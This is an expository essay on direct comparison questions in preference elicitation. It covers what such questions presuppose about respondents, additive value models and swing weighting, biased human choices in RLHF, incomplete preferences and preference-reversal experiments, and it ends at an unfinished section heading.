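# Direct comparison questions in preference elicitation and the assumption that people understand the trade-offs

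## What a direct comparison question asks and what it takes for granted

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone prefers, either by asking them or by watching what they choose. Economists have mostly watched choices, while psychologists have mostly asked questions. The book *Elicitation of Preferences* came out of a Berkeley symposium where the two groups debated these approaches. One of the simplest ways of asking is the direct comparison question, in which the asker names two or more options and asks which one the person prefers, without explaining how they differ. Doctors, pollsters, designers, shop assistants and AI assistants all ask questions like this.

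Suppose an online shop asks a customer looking for a summer shirt whether she prefers viscose or lyocell. She knows neither fabric, but picks lyocell because "viscose" sounds faintly sticky to her. The shop's software records lyocell as her preference and moves lyocell shirts to the top of her page. It would record the same preference for a tailor who chose lyocell after twenty years of handling both fabrics.

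The pair of fabrics comes from *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026), a study of AI shopping agents, which gives it as an example of a preference that people cannot form without doing some research. The customer's ignorance is common. In *Personal, Social, And Environmental Spheres in Consumers' Knowledge of Textile Materials*, Väänänen-Lauterbach, Lewe and Niinimäki (2026) surveyed 900 consumers in Germany, Italy and the UK and found that they generally knew little about where textile materials come from. Earlier research that they review found that people had particular trouble classifying viscose as natural or synthetic. Labels may not help much, since only 13% of respondents in a YouGov survey, reported by the trade news site Fashion Dive, thought in-store labels said enough about the sustainability of forest-derived fibres, which include both viscose and lyocell.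 This evidence is indirect, because knowing where a fibre comes from is different from knowing how it wears, but it gives no reason to think that most shoppers could tell viscose from lyocell.

People sometimes answer survey questions even when they could say that they don't know. Researchers have tested this by asking about things that do not exist. The textbook page *other problems with polls* describes how George Bishop asked Americans about repealing a "1975 public affairs act" that Congress had never passed. About a third took a side. When the question offered "no opinion" as an answer, up to 10% still gave an opinion. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) gave different parts of a sample different versions of questions about three invented issues. They attributed the answers largely to pressure from the wording and from the way interviewers handled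 "don't know". In Britain, Sturgis and Smith (2010) found in *Fictitious issues revisited* that a significant minority were willing to evaluate policies that nobody had proposed.

So most people do not invent an opinion, and even fewer do when they can easily decline to answer. A shop page with two buttons doesn't give them that option. It also names real fabrics, which probably makes answering easier still, because the names at least sound meaningful. Moore (2011), in *Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls*, worries about how such answers are then used. He quotes the political scientist Herbert Asher's complaint that analysts and news organisations treat answers with no real attitude behind them as if they were public opinion. The shop's software makes the same mistake when it treats such an answer as a customer's real preference.

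### Attributes, trade-offs and weights

An attribute is a way in which options differ, such as price or side effects. A trade-off is a gain on one attribute that comes with a loss on another. A weight is a number that shows how much a stated change in one attribute counts toward an option's overall value.

A direct comparison question needs to state the size of each change. Suppose the lyocell shirt costs £10 more than the viscose one and will last a year longer, and the shirts are otherwise alike. Lyocell leaves the customer £5 better off if she values the extra year of wear at £15, but £4 worse off if she values it at £6. She might say sincerely that durability matters more to her than price, but that wouldn't show which shirt is better for her, because it leaves out how much durability and how much money are involved.

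### Other ways of asking

A direct comparison is one of several questions that the shop could have put.

| Form | Put to the shirt buyer | What she has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison question | "Viscose or lyocell?" | The differences between the fabrics, and a view on which of them matter |
| Open question | "What are you looking for in a shirt?" | The relevant attributes, without a prompt |
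| Question about one attribute | "How much do you want to spend?" | A view on that attribute |
| Question about needs | "Where will you wear it, and do you iron?" | Facts about her own life |
| Shown option | A particular shirt, with its price, fabric and care instructions in view | A reaction, and some idea of what the details mean |
| Explanation followed by a question | "Here is how the two fabrics differ. Which would you like?" | A view on the trade-off, once she has understood it |
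| Request for a price | "What is the most you would pay for this one?" | The worth of the whole shirt in money |

The forms differ mostly in who has to work out which fabric suits the customer's life. A question about needs relies on things the customer certainly knows, such as that her office is hot and she has no iron, and leaves the asker to choose a suitable fabric. This works well only if the asker knows fabrics, and the asker still has to guess how much she minds a few creases. In a direct comparison, the customer has to work out how each fabric would suit her and weigh the differences herself.

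When a question shows a person an option, she can see its attributes instead of having to remember how it scores on them. But she learns little more from a label that reads "100% lyocell" than from the word "lyocell" alone. No single format works for every attribute. Saracay and colleagues sort product features by whether a person can form a preference from a question alone, needs to see examples, or needs an explanation first.

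Asking for a price looks like the most precise of these questions, but it may be the hardest to answer. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Gregory (1993) examined surveys in which people state what they would pay for environmental improvements, and traced many of the surveys' problems to unrealistic mental demands on respondents. People can price a shirt much more easily than a wetland because they have bought shirts before.

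### Five presuppositions

The tailor's answer to "viscose or lyocell?" is worth recording because several things are true of the tailor. Anyone who relies on the answer to a direct comparison question presupposes the same things of whoever gave it:

1. The person knows which attributes differ between the options.
2. The person knows how each option scores on those attributes.
3. The person knows what those scores would mean in use.
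4. The person has a settled rate at which to trade one attribute for another.
5. The person would give the same answer to an equivalent question in another form.

These assumptions go back to the first formal economic theories of choice. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic recalls that those theories took decision makers to be completely informed about their possible actions and the consequences, infinitely sensitive to differences between the alternatives, and able to rank the alternatives and pick the best. This may be a useful simplification for a theorist, but a shop that asks a stranger about lyocell relies on it being true of her.

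Not knowing about the attributes themselves (presupposition 1) is the hardest failure for a person to notice. Saracay and colleagues give the example of someone buying their first hiking boots who does not realise that boots run narrow or wide, or that lug depth (the depth of the tread) affects which ground is safe to walk on. This buyer will state a size, budget and colour and feel that the description is complete.

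People can also know that an attribute exists but be wrong about how an option scores on it (presupposition 2). Väänänen-Lauterbach and colleagues describe earlier studies in which some participants said they disliked synthetic materials, then found them in their own clothes. If someone had asked those participants "natural or synthetic?", they would have answered firmly, but their answer would have been a poor guide to what they wore.

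A person can know the scores without knowing what they mean in use (presupposition 3). Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, imagine a father-to-be shopping for his first baby stroller. He can see that some are heavy and some light, but he doesn't know which is better. He might infer that a heavy stroller is better because it is more stable, or that a light one is better because it is easier to steer. People can also be wrong about what using a product will be like. Väänänen-Lauterbach and colleagues note that people expect wool to itch and polyester to make them sweat, but don't always find this when they wear the garment.

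Presupposition 4, a settled rate of exchange, can fail even for someone who knows a product category fairly well. Hoeffler and Ariely's example is a person who has never bought a gas grill but has cooked on the neighbours'. This person has never used a side burner and has noticed that small grills struggle with large quantities of food, and so has a fair idea of which grill to want. But they lack a sense of which trade-offs are worth making, which another shopper develops by comparing similar grills with and without a side burner and seeing what the burner costs. Answering a direct comparison does not require an exact rate, however. The shirt buyer need only know whether another year of wear is worth more or less than £10 to her. If one shirt is better in every respect she cares about, she needs no rate at all.

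Presupposition 5 rests on procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should yield the same order of preference. Slovic compares this to weighing two objects. The heavier one comes out heavier whether the objects are placed on the two sides of a pan balance or weighed separately on a scale. Choosing between two options resembles using the pan balance, and setting a price on each resembles using the scale. With preferences, however, the two methods can disagree. Tversky and Thaler (1990), in *Anomalies*, note that a higher price for option A than for option B does not always mean that A would win a direct comparison. Askers still tend to use whichever form is most convenient. *Measuring labile values*, a research report on people with poorly formed preferences, says they usually assume that people's values are developed enough to be elicited that way.

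### Missing information and missing preference

Presuppositions 1 to 3 concern information about the options, and presuppositions 4 and 5 concern the preference itself. The obvious remedy for a bad question is to explain the options before asking, which supplies only the information that presuppositions 1 to 3 require.

Anna and Ben are each choosing between a lyocell shirt and a viscose shirt. Anna would pay up to £15 for an extra year of wear but doesn't know which fabric lasts longer, so one true sentence about that is all she needs. Ben knows how the fabrics differ but has no idea whether an extra year of wear is worth £10 to him. He picks lyocell when the shop asks him to choose, but names a higher price for the viscose shirt when it asks him for prices. Telling him again how the fabrics differ won't help. If the shop simply asks them both to choose, each may click "lyocell", and the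 shop will have two identical records.

The shop cannot tell from inconsistent answers alone whether a customer lacks information or has no settled preference, because either can cause inconsistency. A better test is to explain the options, check that the customer understands them, and then ask the question in two equivalent forms. If the answers now agree, the customer probably lacked information. If they still differ, the preference was probably unsettled.

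Even this test can mislead. An explanation that opens with durability and spends three sentences on it may persuade the listener that durability is what matters, so that the answers agree because of how the asker explained the options. Experience can also change both information and preference. A parent who pushes a heavy stroller for a year learns what the weight is like and comes to care about it. The split between information and preference therefore describes what a person lacks when asked the question, but supplying one may also change the other.

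People with no settled preference may still answer, and the question then influences what they say. *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a book chapter on measuring unstable values, describes several ways this happens. The question can confuse people, which produces random error. It can hint at a correct response, which produces systematic error. Or it can suggest that their views are clearer than they are, which produces answers that are too extreme. At least the last of these happened to the shirt buyer. The shop offered her two buttons as though she would naturally have a view, and it recorded her response as one.

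### Three umpires

How serious this is depends on what a preference is before anyone asks about it. Tversky and Thaler tell a story, which Slovic quotes, about three baseball umpires describing how they call pitches. The first says, "I call them as I see them." The second says, "I call them as they are." The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

Each umpire represents a view of value. The first is that values exist, as body temperature does, and that people perceive and report them as best they can, perhaps with some bias. The second is that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third is that people commonly make their values while answering. Preferences that people form while answering or choosing, rather than retrieve from memory, are called constructed preferences.

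The second umpire would accept a direct comparison once the customer had the facts. The first would want to ask more than once and in different ways, as a nurse might repeat a doubtful temperature reading. If the third is right, the customer had no earlier value for the answer to match, and the asker can only try to help the customer form one well.

Tversky and Thaler judged that the research they reviewed fitted the third view best. Slovic agrees, but applies the idea only to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, say that people build specific preferences out of more basic values. The shirt buyer, for example, already had views about comfort and money before she came across the word "lyocell".

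The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that preference construction often matters but thinks much of the evidence for it shows only that people find it hard to judge absolute amounts and trade-offs, so they rely on whatever relative comparison is available. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his paper, summarizes his wider argument that researchers have exaggerated construction by using methods likely to produce it, and that inherent preferences, some of them dormant, are common and important. A reply, *Preference construction and preference stability*, objects that "inherent" preference is an unclear concept and that stable preferences are compatible with construction.

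The reply seems right on that last point, because someone who builds a preference afresh each time, from the same basic values and in the same circumstances, will keep giving the same answer. Stable answers to one question therefore cannot show which umpire is right. A better test is to keep the options the same and change how the question is asked.

### When a direct comparison is enough

Hoeffler and Ariely doubt that people construct their preferences for every decision, because ignoring what they had learned from earlier ones would waste effort. They consider construction a good approximation for people new to a category, and the economists' view that preferences already exist a good one for experienced buyers. The second stroller buyer in their example has already owned a heavy stroller. She is certain that lighter is better and that weight matters most, and she looks only at light models.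 "Heavy or light?" is a good question for her, as "the usual, or the dark roast?" is for a regular who has drunk plenty of both.

These people are qualified to answer because they have experience of both options, under the names the asker uses and for the purpose they now have in mind. Frequent buying is not enough. Someone may have worn viscose every summer for ten years without reading a label, and know the word no better than the customer in the shop. The experienced parent may also need to think again if she has moved from a house to a fourth-floor flat and must now carry the stroller up the stairs.

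A direct comparison can also work for a newcomer when a wrong answer does little harm and the person can easily change it. If the shop shows lyocell shirts first for that visit only, a customer who chose wrong just scrolls for a few more seconds. But if it hides every viscose shirt from then on, she may never see the one she would have liked.

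## What a choice between two options can and cannot reveal in theory

A buyer can satisfy all five presuppositions and still reveal very little with one answer. If she picks boot A over boot B, the shop learns which of those two boots she wants. But a shop that stocks two hundred boots also wants to know why she chose A, because only her reasons can help it predict what she would think of the other 198. Decision analysts, who help people and organisations with difficult choices, have a standard model for inferring reasons from choices.

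### The additive model

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the model in their 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, write it roughly like this:

v(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x is an option and x₁ to xₙ are its levels on n attributes. The function v₁ scores the level on the first attribute from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best, and v₂ to vₙ do the same for the other attributes. The weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, so an option's value is a weighted average of its scores. The person prefers the option with the higher value.

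With three or more attributes, the formula can represent someone's preferences only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that her trade-offs among any group of attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. If a boot buyer would pay an extra £10 to save 200 grams when the boots fit well, she must also be willing to pay it when they fit badly. This is reasonable if all the boots are wearable, but not if some are too tight to walk in, because she would have no reason to pay to make those lighter.

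### Why a weight needs a range

Suppose the boots in a shop cost between £60 and £160, and a buyer who understands boots has these weights:

| Attribute | Weight | Boot A's score | Boot B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.3 | 0.8 (£80) | 0.4 (£120) |
| Lightness | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Fit | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Overall value | | 0.46 | 0.67 |

Boot B is better for her by 0.21. Suppose the shop stops selling boots that cost less than £80 or more than £120. On the new price scale, boot A scores 1 and boot B scores 0. If the shop keeps the price weight at 0.3, B's lead shrinks to 0.03, although neither the boots nor the buyer has changed. The old weight is wrong for the new scale because it measured what a £100 difference in price was worth to her, and the scale now covers only £40. The correct price weight is about 0.15, with the other two weights scaled up so that the total is still 1.

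So "how important is price to you, compared with fit?" has no definite answer unless the question specifies how much each would change, as with durability and price in the shirt example. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, call such questions inadequately defined and point out that "importance weights" have no mathematical definition. In the alternative, swing weighting, the analyst asks the person to imagine an option at its worst level on every attribute. The analyst then asks which attribute she would most like to move from worst to best, and how much the other moves are worth by comparison.

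Decision analysts have agreed on this for decades. Parnell and Trainor quote several of them, including Edwards and Barron, who wrote in 1994 that a rating technique called SMART was not "intellectually acceptable" because it ignored ranges. The UK government's guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, calls swing weighting the critical element of the method. People still find swing weighting unnatural. Parnell and Trainor report that their students say they understand it but go back to rating importance when they meet attributes they think they know well.

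A direct comparison question avoids this problem, at least in principle, because two particular boots differ by particular amounts and the buyer never has to say what "importance" means. This does not settle what her answer implies about her weights.

### What one choice implies about the weights

Suppose the shop knows how both boots score but doesn't know the buyer's weights. If she picks A, and the shop takes that as a correct report of her preference, then A must have the higher value. Write p, l and f for her weights on price, lightness and fit. Subtracting B's scores from A's gives

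0.4p + 0.1l − 0.7f > 0

Every set of weights is a point in a space with three coordinates, p, l and f. The points where the left-hand side equals zero form a plane. The buyer's answer shows which side of the plane her weights are on, but not where on that side. To narrow them down, the shop has to ask about other pairs of boots, each of which adds another plane. It can use Bayesian methods to choose the pairs efficiently.

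Now return to the first-time buyer who doesn't know that boots run narrow or wide. Suppose that her weights would be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 if she understood what a bad fit does to a long walk. These are her true weights for the purpose of the example. Because she doesn't know about fit, she considers only price and lightness. If she keeps them in the same proportion to each other, their weights become 0.6 and 0.4. She then values the boots as follows:

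- Boot A: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72
- Boot B: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.44

She picks A by a wide margin. If the shop assumes she understood the choice, it can work out the most weight, f, that she could put on fit. A's biggest advantage is its price, so A does best if all the remaining weight is on price. Even then, A wins only if 0.4(1 − f) is greater than 0.7f, which requires f to be below about 0.36. Her true weight on fit is 0.5, so the shop has ruled out her true weights. If it began by treating every combination of weights as equally likely, it has discarded about 56% of them.

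Asking her more questions makes this worse. She will answer each one as if fit counted for nothing, so the shop's estimate of fit's weight will fall towards zero. Her answers will also be perfectly consistent, which the shop could easily take as a sign that she knows what she wants.

Experienced decision-makers also leave out attributes. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research by Nutt which found that firms often use too few criteria to evaluate strategic alternatives, and that organisations make better decisions with a wider set.

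### Why a model of random error does not help

The shop might reply that nobody should take a single answer so literally, because people make mistakes. The usual way to allow for this is to assume that people tend to choose the better option, and do so more reliably when the gap in value is larger:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(v(A) − v(B))))

When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β rises she makes fewer mistakes. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. AI researchers often call the same assumption Boltzmann rationality, and they rely on it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of responses.

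With β = 10, the buyer would choose A only about 11% of the time if she had her true weights in mind. Because she isn't thinking about fit, she chooses it about 94% of the time. One answer of "A" no longer completely rules out her true weights, which is an improvement, but it still favours the theory that fit doesn't matter to her by almost nine to one. After five such answers, to comparisons with the same gaps in value, the odds are about 48,000 to one. Asking many questions would average out random slips, but not her mistake, because it goes the same way each time.

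Several papers on learning from human choices identify this weakness. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that a fixed β treats every departure from a person's real preference as uniform noise and so leaves out systematic bias. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that someone who fitted the Boltzmann model perfectly would have to estimate the values of the options perfectly. On this reading, the model assumes that people value the options correctly and err only in choosing between them, whereas the boot buyer errs in valuing them.

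False beliefs cause the same problem as missing ones. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows how a system that learns from a person's choices can confuse her goals with her beliefs. In one example, the person misunderstands where her moves will take her. The system infers that she highly values moving left from the leftmost cell, even though that move leaves her where she was and carries a penalty.

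One possible repair, used in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, is to lower β for the answers most likely to be biased, so that they count for less. But the shop would first have to know which answers to distrust, and nothing in the buyer's record shows that hers are biased.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analyses a milder version of the problem, in which people notice a difference only faintly. It distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the important difference is hidden. People may split nearly 50–50 in both cases, and under the standard model either split implies that the options are nearly equal in value.

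Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A is the best of three options, B is second and C is last. People barely notice the differences that make A better than B and C, but they easily see why B is better than C. Suppose 60% choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C. The majority chooses the better option in every pair, but the standard model, which fits one score to each option, ranks B first. B's large win over C raises its score more than A's two narrow wins raise A's.

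More answers of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Xing proves that for any set of choice rates and any values assigned to the options, some combination of attention and default tendencies would explain the data. In the boot example, a record of choices favouring A could equally come from a buyer who doesn't care about fit or from one who would care a great deal but has never heard of it. Halving people's attention roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to tell which option is better, and with no attention, no number is enough. Choosing the questions more cleverly doesn't make up for this, and telling the buyer about fit would help more.

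### Indifference, ignorance and incomplete preference

So far the buyer has had a definite set of weights, even if she wasn't using all of them. Some people don't have one. In the earlier shirt example, Anna didn't know which fabric lasted longer, while Ben knew but wasn't sure whether an extra year of wear was worth £10 to him. A third customer, Clara, knows both shirts well and likes them equally. If the shop offers only two buttons, all three may click "lyocell".

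Economists call a person's preferences complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Clara's preferences are complete, but Ben's are not, because he neither prefers one shirt nor regards them as equally good. Anna's may be complete once she has the facts.

Asking again does not help much, because any of the three might switch. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes a 1959 warning from Davidson and Marschak that if researchers read every switch as a sign of indifference, indifference would probably become "all-pervasive". Complete indifference is also consistent with any record of choices, as *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) observes, because someone who is indifferent between all options could choose any of them.

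A better method is to let people choose more than one option. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment that did this. For 83% of the subjects analysed, the preferences that best matched their choices included at least one tie, and the average number of ties was more than three. If ties are that common, questions that force people to pick one of two options must record many preferences that people don't have.

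To tell Clara from Ben, the shop can make a small improvement to the lyocell shirt by taking £1 off its price. It then asks again, this time with a "no preference" button. If Clara liked the shirts equally, she must now prefer lyocell, because the discount improves a shirt she liked exactly as much as the viscose one. Ben may still be unable to choose, since he doesn't know whether an extra year is worth £9 either, and that would show he wasn't indifferent.

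The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces this reasoning to a hint by Leonard Savage in 1954 and a version that Duncan Luce published in 1958 and credited to Raiffa. Philosophers later applied it to value itself. In Joseph Raz's example, a person chooses between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one, so the original two can't have been equally good.

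Philosophers disagree about what follows from this. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test can't distinguish incomparable options from cases where "better than" is vague. Others reply that the careers do have a definite ranking but that we don't know enough to see it. Ruth Chang proposes a fourth relation, in which two things are comparable but "on a par". For Wlodek Rabinowicz, two things are on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either one. If law and music are on a par in this sense, someone who picks law could reasonably have picked music, and an asker would be wrong to conclude from her answer that law suits her better.

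A shop doesn't need to settle this dispute. It matters more to the shop that Anna can respond to the discount just as Ben does. She still doesn't know which shirt lasts longer after £1 comes off the price. The test separates indifference from incomplete preference only if the person already understands the options. The discount also has to be large enough for Clara to care about, or she may ignore it too.

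Another test has the same limitation. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes Danan and Ziegelmeyer's proposal to treat two options as incomparable for a person if she would pay a small price to postpone the choice. Clara has no reason to pay. Ben might pay for time to think, but Anna might also pay for time to look up the fabrics.

### How hard the comparison is

People can also know the options, have definite weights, and still get the answer wrong because they struggle to add everything up. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose a measure of this difficulty. For each attribute, take the difference between the options and multiply it by the weight. The ratio is then

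(the overall difference in value) ÷ (the sum of all the weighted differences, ignoring their signs)

The ratio runs from 0 to 1. If one option is at least as good as the other on every attribute and better on at least one, the ratio is 1 and the comparison is as easy as possible. If large advantages nearly cancel out large disadvantages, the ratio is close to 0.

The paper illustrates this with three phone plans. Plan X costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte, plan Y costs $10.95 plus $4.45, and plan Z costs $32 plus $1.60. For someone who uses 6 gigabytes a month, X is about $6 cheaper than Y, and the ratio is 0.98 because Y's only advantage is five cents on the monthly fee. Y is about $4 cheaper than Z, which is not a much smaller saving, but the ratio is only 0.10. To see that Y is cheaper, the customer has to weigh its $21 advantage on the monthly fee against its $17 disadvantage on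 data charges.

Shubatt and Yang tested the measure on 662 choices between phone plans with two, three or four kinds of fee. They recruited 428 people for the main experiment and 65 for a second one with different data usage. Each person made 50 choices on behalf of an imaginary customer, ten of them repeats of earlier questions. The subjects knew how much data the customer used, so the cheaper plan was always the right answer. They could earn a bonus based on the money they saved.

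People contradicted their earlier answer about 5% of the time when one plan was better or nearly better on every fee, and more than four times as often at the lowest ratios. The fitted error rate falls from 32% at a ratio of 0 to 6% at a ratio of 1. At low ratios people also took longer and felt less certain. These patterns hardly changed when the researchers controlled for the amount of money at stake, so people weren't just being careless about plans that cost nearly the same. The model accounted for 70% of the variation in choices that any model could be expected to predict.

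The researchers supplied both the facts and the weights, so nobody in this experiment lacked information or had unsettled preferences. So if someone's answers still disagree in the test suggested earlier, where the options are explained and the question is then asked in two equivalent forms, she may have an unsettled preference, or she may just have found the sum hard. Laying out the total cost of each plan would help with the second problem but not with Ben's.

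In the boot example, B is better by 0.21 for the informed buyer, and the weighted differences add up to 0.12 + 0.02 + 0.35 = 0.49, so the ratio is 0.43. The buyer who doesn't know about fit sees only that one boot is both cheaper and lighter, so her ratio is 1. If boots behaved like phone plans, the informed buyer would choose the boot she considers worse about 21% of the time, and the uninformed buyer about 6% of the time. The uninformed buyer would also answer faster and feel surer. A shop that treated hesitation or inconsistency as signs of poor understanding would therefore conclude that the informed buyer understood less.

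### The case for comparisons

Despite these limitations, decision analysts use comparisons constantly, partly because the alternatives have serious problems of their own.

One alternative to offering a choice is to ask how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. Some theorists object that such a question doesn't correspond to any choice, real or hypothetical. Smith and Dyer quote the economist Mark Machina, who wrote that he would respond to a question about strength of preference "by asking what it meant". The objection doesn't apply to asking which of two jobs someone would take, because that question describes a choice.

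Smith and Dyer give the example of a new doctor weighing offers of academic posts. An analyst wants to know how much she values living in Los Angeles over Ann Arbor. If she would be indifferent between a salary of $100,000 in Los Angeles and one of $120,000 in Ann Arbor, after adjusting for the cost of living and with equal prestige, then living in Los Angeles is worth $20,000 a year to her. The analyst can use that figure to remove location from the comparison, do the same with prestige, and rank the offers by adjusted salary. The "even swaps" method removes attributes one at a time in this way. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls such a rate of exchange a value trade-off, and the analyst can find it by having her compare two jobs, without asking her for a weight.

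Questions about one attribute at a time are easier to answer, but they can mislead. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life at its quality times the square root of its length in years times a factor for consumption. Quality runs from 0.2 to 1. An analyst asks what level of quality would give half the improvement from worst to best, and the person naturally says 0.6. But the correct answer for an additive model of her preferences is 0.447, and a model built on answers like 0.6 can rank her options wrongly. To arrive at 0.447, she would have to notice that 50 years at quality 0.2 are worth the same to her as 10 years at 0.447, and that 50 years at 0.447 are worth the same as 10 years in perfect health. These comparisons between whole lives are the correct questions, but Smith and Dyer say that almost nobody asks them because they are so hard to answer.

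Shubatt and Yang's model gives another reason to prefer choices to prices. When a comparison is difficult, the model predicts that people choosing between two options will make more mistakes but still pick the better one more often than not. If they instead value an option by comparing it with a list of prices, their answers will be biased towards the middle of the list. Shubatt and Yang don't conclude that choices are always the better method, and their prediction is about people who already know the attributes, so it doesn't apply to the boot buyer's mistake.

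Comparisons can also reveal preferences that a person couldn't have described. In *When to Ask a Question*, a 2026 conference paper, Park, Donahue and Raghavan consider a traveller who asks a language model to plan a trip. Visitors to the city tend to be of two types: those who like museums and historical sites, and those who like restaurants and cafes. The traveller doesn't know the city, so she doesn't know which type she is. The model can ask "Would you prefer location A or X?" and infer the rest of her preferences from the answer. Similarly, someone who wants help with an email may not respond well to a question about whether it should be polite, but can easily say whether it should open with a salutation.

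Their mathematical version gives each user a yes-or-no preference on each of n features. Each user belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but departs from her group's taste on any given feature with probability p. Each question burdens her as much as one wrong guess. Suppose there are ten features, the two groups are the same size and p is 0.1. With no questions, the system gets five features wrong on average. With one question, it makes about 1.6 wrong guesses on the other nine, for a total burden of 2.6. If p is 0.4, one question leaves about 4.3 wrong guesses, for a total of 5.3, so the system does better not to ask.

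Asking also stops being worthwhile, on average, when one group is much larger. If 90% of users belong to it and p is 0.1, the system should guess the majority's tastes. This works well for most users, but the system gets about nine out of ten features wrong for those in the minority. Park and colleagues argue that a designer who cares about minority users may have reason to ask more questions. They also tried the idea on data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. When each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess, four questions gave the best average result, but nine or ten were best once the researchers put a high enough value on equality between users.

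### What these methods still take for granted

The analyst's question and the travel question both make less severe demands than "viscose or lyocell?", but they drop different presuppositions.

| Presupposition | Analyst comparing described jobs | Language model asking "A or X?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She knows which attributes differ | The analyst lists them | Not needed, if she can judge each place as a whole |
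| 2. She knows how the options score | The analyst states the scores | She must know enough about A and X to judge them |
| 3. She knows what the scores mean in use | Still needed | Still needed for A and X, but not for the other places |
| 4. She has a settled rate of exchange | Still needed, and more precisely than in a simple choice | She needs only a settled preference between A and X |
| 5. She would answer an equivalent question in the same way | Still needed, though the analyst can check | Still needed, because the system builds on each answer |

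The second row of the travel example is weak because the traveller doesn't know the city. Park and colleagues assume that users know their own preferences on each item and that the system only has to discover them. If the system gives the traveller only the names of two places, she is in the same position as the shirt buyer, and the system will plan the rest of her holiday from her guess. The question works if "A" is described as a museum of Roman glass and "X" as a noisy fish restaurant, because she can draw on her experience of other museums and restaurants.

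The analyst's procedure makes presupposition 4 harder to satisfy. Like the shirt buyer, a doctor who only has to choose can do so with a rough rate of exchange, but she needs a precise one to say that $120,000 in Ann Arbor would be exactly as good as $100,000 in Los Angeles. Presupposition 5 may also fail here, because people tend to give the most prominent attribute more weight when they choose than when they match options in this way.

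Listing the attributes protects the person only if the list is complete. An analyst who knew no more about boots than the first-time buyer would carefully explain only price and lightness, and the buyer would choose boot A.

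## Experiments that change the form of the question

Psychologists have used simple bets to test presupposition 5, that a person would give the same answer to an equivalent question in another form. They tell people everything about two bets, ask for a preference in two ways, and check whether the answers agree. An analyst describing two boots can easily leave out an attribute that matters, but there is almost nothing to leave out of a simple bet because it consists of some amounts of money and the chance of each.

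### Two bets in Las Vegas

In 1968 Slovic and his fellow psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein noticed that the chances of winning and losing had the most influence on people's choices between bets, while the amounts of money had the most influence on the prices people set for them. Slovic recalls that this led them to predict that they could design two bets so that a person would choose one but put a higher price on the other.

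In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Slovic and Lichtenstein ran three experiments to test whether people would choose one bet but bid more for another. They varied whether people named buying or selling prices, and whether people played the bets for real or earned an hourly wage. People who chose the bet with the better chance of winning often bid more for the one with the bigger prize, a pattern researchers call a preference reversal.

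Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then took the experiment from college students to Las Vegas, where they ran it on the floor of the Four Queens Casino. One pair of bets looked like this:

| | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 12 chips, with a chance of 11/12 | 24 chips, with a chance of 1/12 |
| Long shot | 79 chips, with a chance of 2/12 | 5 chips, with a chance of 10/12 |

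A chip was worth 25 cents, and each bet was worth exactly 9 chips on average. The gamblers first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. About 88% of all the gamblers did so, so knowing which bet someone had chosen would hardly have helped predict which one she would price higher.

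Missing information cannot be the whole explanation. Like Ben with his two shirts, the gamblers gave opposite answers to the two questions even though they had the facts about both options. They could see every attribute and score, and they knew what a chip would buy.

The inconsistency can also cost people money. Suppose a gambler prefers the safer bet when she chooses, but values it at 10 chips and the long shot at 20. An experimenter sells her the long shot for 20 chips, swaps it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and then buys the safer bet back for 10. She has lost 10 chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter can start again. Slovic says that some people kept to their answers, so they could be exploited this way.

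In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, Lichtenstein questioned a male student about a similar pair. Bet A offered an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150, while bet B offered a 35/36 chance of winning 400 and otherwise lost 100. Both were worth about 385 points on average. The student chose B all three times, but he bid 500, 650 and 550 points for A and 400 each time for B, the most he could win on B. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

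### Economists try to remove the effect

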